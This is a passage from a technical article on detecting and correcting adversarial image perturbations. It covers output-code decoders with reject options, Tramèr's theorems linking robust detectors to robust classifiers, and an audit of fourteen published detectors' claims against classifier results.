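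An attacker can better attack the all-bits rule by choosing a wrong class and pushing the raw output of every bit network towards that class's codeword, which requires no substitute for the decoder. Zhang, Tondi and colleagues had already done this against a different output code, and with a large confidence margin most of their attacks on CIFAR-10 produced the exact codeword of a wrong class. The margin required larger changes to the images, but part of the increase went into making the bits confident. An attacker who only needs the bits to fall on the right side of the threshold could probably use smaller changes.

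Requiring all the bits to agree therefore makes an attack somewhat harder, but does not stop an attacker who aims for a complete codeword. No one has yet tested such an attack on the Reed–Muller networks at a fixed budget, so how much the requirement helps them is unknown.

### Treating uncertain bits as missing

A decoder can also ignore individual bits that look unreliable. In the internal rule that Marrocco and colleagues proposed, a bit classifier gives no answer if its output is too close to 0.5. The decoder then compares only the remaining bits. If ν of those are wrong and μ bits are missing, it is guaranteed to find the right class when

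2ν + μ < d

A wrong bit therefore counts twice as much as a missing one. In the seven-bit example, if bits 1 and 6 of an aeroplane are wrong, the output is tied between aeroplane, bird and dog. If the classifier for bit 1 is uncertain and gives no answer instead, the remaining six bits differ from the aeroplane code in one place and from every other code in at least two, so the decoder returns "aeroplane".

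Leaving out bits improves this guarantee only if more than half of them would have been wrong. Marrocco and colleagues compared their two rules on four ordinary datasets, using small decision trees as the bit classifiers. Neither rule was consistently better. Combining them, by first leaving out uncertain bits and then rejecting strings still too far from a codeword, usually gave fewer errors for the same number of rejections. The exception was a dataset of spoken vowels, where the distance rule alone did better at rejection rates below about 18%.

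*Embedding Reject Option in ECOC Through LDPC Codes* (Marrocco, Simeone and Tortorella, 2007) uses a low-density parity-check code to recover missing bits. Each check involves only a few bits, so the decoder can fill in missing values step by step. This could help with outputs that are uncertain by accident, but if an attacker makes the classifier output wrong bits with high confidence, the decoder won't mark them as missing.

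### Correcting and detecting without rounding

More recent work keeps the uncertainty in each bit instead of rounding it. Görnhardt and colleagues designed a decoder that corrects the network's output to the closest valid class probabilities. It uses the size of that correction, in place of Hamming distance, to flag altered images. The system always computes the class probabilities, but it can refuse to use them if the correction is larger than a threshold.

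Görnhardt and colleagues also applied this to object-detection networks, which locate and name the objects in a picture. They scored each image by comparing the size of the adjustment with the size that a second model predicted for clean images. With a standard object-detection network, a randomly chosen altered image scored higher than a clean one 74.4% of the time. Using an ordinary network's highest class probability instead gave 61.2%, and a method that runs the network three times on differently simplified images gave 69.8%. The code lowered average precision on clean images from 41.0% to 40.4%, a difference within the experiment's uncertainty.

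The improvement came from the attacks; on the two kinds of random noise, the new score was right 50.2% and 51.2% of the time, about the same as guessing. In the street-scene task, the code helped most with the attack that was hardest to detect. An ordinary network's uncertainty scored 45.0% on that attack, worse than guessing, because attacked images often produced lower uncertainty than clean ones. The best code-based score reached 75.9%.

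These attacks targeted the network's predictions and were not designed to keep the adjustment small. As with the Reed–Muller networks, an attacker could instead aim for the exact codeword of a wrong class. The decoder would then have nothing to adjust, so the score would not reveal the attack.

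## Why detecting and correcting are about equally hard

Detecting altered images has not been easier in practice than classifying them correctly, even though a detector only has to flag an altered image, not name its class. Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021) point out in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection* that adaptive attacks later broke most detectors. Two theorems by Tramèr help explain why. They show that a detector robust to changes up to ε can be turned into a classifier robust to changes up to ε/2, and vice versa, though neither construction is fast enough to use.

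### How to count the errors

Let x be a clean image, y its class and x̂ any image within distance ε of x. For a classifier that cannot refuse, the robust error is the share of clean images for which at least one allowed change leads to a wrong class:

R(f, ε) = E [ max over x̂ of 1{f(x̂) ≠ y} ]

Here 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over images. For a detector, the definition becomes

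R⊥(f, ε) = E [ max over x̂ of 1{f(x) ≠ y, or f(x̂) is neither y nor ⊥} ]

A detector fails on an image if it mislabels or refuses the clean version, or if it accepts an altered version and gives it the wrong class. Suppose it mislabels 4 of 100 clean photographs and refuses 6, and an attacker can make it accept a wrong class for 15 of the other 90. Its robust error is (4 + 6 + 15)/100 = 25%.

### From a detector to a classifier

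The first theorem states that a detector with robust error β at distance ε can be turned into a classifier with robust error at most β at distance ε/2. The classifier runs the detector on the input image and returns the detector's class if the detector accepts the image. Otherwise, it searches the images within ε/2 of the input for one that the detector accepts, and returns the class of that image. If there is none, it guesses.

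For example, the detector might be robust at ε = 8/255 on a clean photograph x of a cat. It then labels x "cat", and it either labels every image within 8/255 of x "cat" or rejects it (⊥). An attacker turns x into x̂ by changing each pixel value by at most 4/255.

If the detector accepts x̂, its answer must be "cat", because x̂ is within 8/255 of x. If it refuses, the search begins, and the search cannot come back empty: x itself is within 4/255 of x̂, and the detector accepts x. The proof needs the rule about clean images at exactly this step. The search may find some other accepted image x′ instead of x, but by the triangle inequality

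d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255

so x′ is also in the region where the detector returns only "cat" or ⊥. Since the detector accepted x′, the answer is "cat". The classifier is right about every image on which the detector was robust.

A simple example shows why correcting works only for changes half as large as those a detector can catch. If an image of a cat is at 0 on a line and an image of a dog is at 10, a detector that accepts only those two points catches every change smaller than 10. A classifier has to divide the line somewhere, so it can guarantee the right label for both images only when the change is smaller than 5.

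### From a classifier to a detector

The second theorem starts with a classifier that has robust error β at distance ε/2. The detector accepts an image only if the classifier gives the same answer for every image within ε/2 of it.

With ε = 8/255 again, suppose the classifier correctly labels every image within 4/255 of the cat image x. The detector then accepts x. If an attacker moves x by up to 8/255 to x̂, the image halfway between them is within 4/255 of both, so the classifier labels it "cat". The detector accepts x̂ only if the classifier gives the same label to every image within 4/255 of x̂. The halfway image is one of these, so if the detector accepts x̂, the label must be "cat".

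Turning a robust classifier into a detector lowers accuracy on clean images, because the detector also refuses clean images close to a decision boundary. Tramèr put the robust accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 classifier of the time, trained without external data, at about 79% for a budget of 4/255. The theorem turns it into a slow detector with robust accuracy of at least 79% at 8/255, but its guaranteed accuracy on clean images is also only 79%. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives 66.6% as the best result at 8/255 for a classifier that must always answer, so allowing refusals adds about 12 points at the same budget in this comparison.

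### Why a slow classifier matters

The first construction has to search a huge space for every image the detector rejects. For a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation limit of 4/255 allows up to nine settings for each of the 3,072 pixel values, or up to 9³⁰⁷² candidate images. A gradient search is faster but may miss images the detector would accept. Tramèr thinks an efficient version of the reduction is implausible, at least with this approach.

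The construction is slow but needs no extra training data, because it uses the detector unchanged and does its extra work only when classifying an image. That matters because robust classifiers seem to be limited more by data than by computing. Tramèr cites a proof by Schmidt and colleagues that, for one artificial task, greater robustness requires more data however much computing is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% accuracy on attacked training images, so the difficulty is achieving the same robustness on new images. If a detector's results imply a slow classifier far better than any known, either its designers have unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification or the results are wrong. The theorem doesn't show which, but Tramèr clearly suspects that the results are wrong.

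If a limit on classifiers holds regardless of computing time, it also implies a limit on detectors. If every classifier with a certain clean accuracy must fail on a share β of images at distance ε, every detector with that clean accuracy must fail on at least β at distance 2ε. (Tramèr's text has ε/2 here, but the theorem gives 2ε.) Proofs that robust classifiers exist but take too long to find do not imply such a limit, because a slow classifier would not contradict them.

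A strong detector would be less surprising if extra computing could make models more robust, and some evidence since 2022 suggests that it can. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that when OpenAI's o1 language models spent more computing on reasoning before they answered, the success rate of attacks fell towards zero in many tests, without adversarial training. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit in smaller open models, but more reasoning made the models less robust when the attacker could see the intermediate steps. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra computing mostly helps models that are already robust.

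*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves that computation done after the input arrives can give robustness that no fixed model of limited size provides. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and a task built for the purpose. The paper also cites a 2022 test by Croce and colleagues of defences that do extra computation on each input. Under adaptive attacks, none improved on fixed defences. That test is the closest to Tramèr's setting, so the premise still looks reasonable for small changes to images.

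### What fourteen detectors implied

Tramèr applied the first theorem to 14 published detectors. Few had reported a robust error in the form the theorem needs, so Tramèr often bounded it by adding the share of clean images the classifier got wrong, the share of clean images the detector rejected, and the share of attacks it missed. For a CIFAR-10 detector that Raghuram and colleagues published in 2021, these shares were 5%, 20% and 19%, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The sum may count an image twice, so the robust error implied by a paper's results could be lower than this bound.

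The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. The last column is the accuracy of the best classifier then available at half the detector's budget.

| Detector's budget | Accuracy claimed, with refusals | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
| ℓ2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| ℓ2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| ℓ2, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
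| ℓ∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| ℓ∞, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| ℓ∞, 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |

The third row shows a detector by Miller, Wang and Kesidis. If its 75% at 2.9 were right, a slow classifier could reach 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best actual classifier reached 30%. Across the survey's three datasets, the results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier well beyond the best then known, though none of the papers claimed this.

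The least believable result was on MNIST, where Raghuram and colleagues allowed ℓ2 changes of up to 8.9, more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker who can make changes this large can often replace a 3 with a genuine 8, which a good detector should accept as an 8. The reported results still implied an accuracy of at least 74%.

Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks and treated the results as if they covered every attack. Others used adaptive attacks that were probably too weak. The comparison needs redoing as classifiers improve, but progress since 2022 has not made all of these claims plausible. The detector in the fifth row implies a classifier that reaches 96% at 2/255, while the 2026 classifier that Huang and colleagues trained with diffusion features reaches only 91.74% at the same perturbation size.

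Passing the check is weak evidence that a detector works as claimed, because an exaggerated result can still fall below the best classifier's accuracy. For example, the 66% in the sixth row would pass even if the true figure were 20%.

### Certified detectors and classifiers

Certified defences don't rely on testing with strong attacks, because they prove that no allowed change to an image can cause a misclassification. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) introduced one such method, CROWN-IBP. It starts with the range each pixel value can take and works out, layer by layer, a range that must contain each output. If the true class scores higher than every other class throughout those ranges, the image is certified. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the method certified 33.1% of test images, and 34.6% were still classified correctly under the PGD attack,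 so the network's true robust accuracy lies between the two. The network's accuracy on clean images was only 46.0%.

Sheikholeslami and colleagues trained a certified detector by giving the network an extra output, ⊥, for refusing an input. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022) describes their loss as the sum of three terms: the ordinary loss on clean images, the worst-case loss without refusals, and the smaller of the classifier's loss and the detector's. An altered image adds little to the third term if the network either labels it correctly or refuses it.

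Tramèr compared this detector with CROWN-IBP at half the budget.

| Detector's budget | Certified accuracy, with refusals | Certified classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The detector runs efficiently and comes within two points of what the second theorem predicts. However, this comparison uses only two pairs of figures, and both methods compute their guarantees from similar ranges, which may account for some of the agreement. Tramèr also cautions that the reduction means less for certified defences. With unlimited time, one could certify any robust classifier by checking every image within the budget, so it would not be surprising if a slow certified classifier beat the best fast one.

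### When refusing small changes costs something

Both theorems let a detector refuse altered images for free, however small the change. Chen and colleagues extended the second construction to the case where refusing is an error for changes up to a share α of the budget. They start with a two-class classifier and refuse every input within δε of its decision boundary. The robust error of the result is at most the original classifier's robust error at distance

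ε′ = max{ (α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε }

The first term keeps a small change from moving a clean image into the refusal zone, so the image must still lie more than δε from the boundary after a change of αε. The second term keeps a large change from moving an image across the zone, since an attacker must push the image to the boundary and then δε past it to get a wrong answer.

The two terms are equal when δ = (1 − α)/2, which gives the smallest value, ε′ = (1 + α)ε/2. For ε = 8/255, the original classifier has to withstand changes of 4/255 if refusing an altered image never counts as an error, which is Tramèr's case. It has to withstand 6/255 if refusing changes up to ε/2 is an error, and 8/255 if every refusal is. The benefit of being able to refuse shrinks steadily as more refusals count as errors. Chen and colleagues also proved that, on some data, no classifier with a reject option can beat this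 bound.

Their consistency check is a fast approximation of the same idea, with a short PGD attack in place of the exhaustive search. It searches only within about 1.4/255 of each image, much less than the 4/255 in the theorem, because they set the distance so that the check refuses about 5% of the clean images the network classifies correctly. The best version scored 57.1% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 when refusals didn't count as errors. By the first theorem, that implies a slow classifier that scores 57.1% at 4/255, well under the 79% that real classifiers had reached.

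Palumbo and colleagues combined the check with transduction, in which the defender trains on the whole batch of unlabelled test images before answering. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the combination scored 73.9% and refused 20.8% of the inputs. Refusal alone scored 63.4%, and transduction alone scored 51.6%. They cite the 79% limit as a sign that their evaluation is reliable, but the theorem covers detectors fixed before the attack, and theirs changes with each batch.

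### Codes over images and codes over bits

Tramèr compares the first construction to minimum-distance decoding. A clean image corresponds to a codeword, the attacker's change is the noise, and the classifier searches for a nearby codeword. The same factor of two separates detection from correction in Hamming's codes. But nobody has a list of all clean images, so the construction uses the detector instead and treats any image it accepts as a codeword.

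An output code instead measures distance between strings of predicted bits. A decoder for ten classes compares one string with ten codewords, which takes almost no time, whereas Tramèr's classifier has to search through images. But we can't infer from the distance in bits how far apart two classes are in pixels.

The theorem still applies to an output code that refuses inputs, because it treats the whole system as a detector. If the decoder accepts only exact codewords, the theorem's construction would handle a refused image by searching neighbouring images for one whose bits match a codeword exactly, not by correcting the refused bits. So the theorem does not imply that raising the correction radius from 0 to 3 gives a classifier robust at half the perturbation budget.

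The Reed–Muller networks that Fentham and colleagues tested on MNIST pass the check easily. With no error correction, they failed to classify 3.3% of clean digits and gave wrong answers on 2.2% of attacked ones at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. These failures total at most 5.5%, which implies a slow classifier with at least 94.5% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.05. CROWN-IBP had already reached a certified accuracy of 97.8% at 0.1, twice that budget, without rejecting any inputs.

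### Where the equivalence ends

The proof needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Tramèr gives adversarial patches as a case where the inequality fails. A patch attack replaces a small block of pixels, and the usual measure of its size is the number of neighbouring pixels it covers. Putting one small patch in the top left corner and another in the bottom right produces an image that no single small patch could produce from the original.

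It also matters that an image has one correct class. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, studied attackers who may send any input, not only altered copies of clean ones, and assumed that attacker and defender both have limited computing power. They found that detecting and correcting are again equivalent for classification, but not for tasks with many valid outputs, such as writing text. Under cryptographic assumptions, they constructed such a task, in which a defender can correct but cannot detect. Gluch and colleagues explain how a proof for classification can depend on unique labels. If two networks label an image differently, at least one is wrong, so a defender can treat disagreement as a warning. This does not carry over to a writing task, where two different answers may both be good. They add that Tramèr's reduction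 does not cover their setting, partly because they measure how often a defender flags a batch of inputs, not whether it catches each one.

Tramèr's theorems also don't cover inputs that belong to no class. Each proof starts with a clean image and its correct label y, then considers altered versions of that image. An input with no class has no y, and the only right response is to reject it (⊥), which the constructed classifier can never do. A system may therefore be very good at rejecting unfamiliar inputs without this implying anything about robust classification. For example, one detector that Stutz and colleagues tested was good at rejecting random noise but poor at handling altered photographs.
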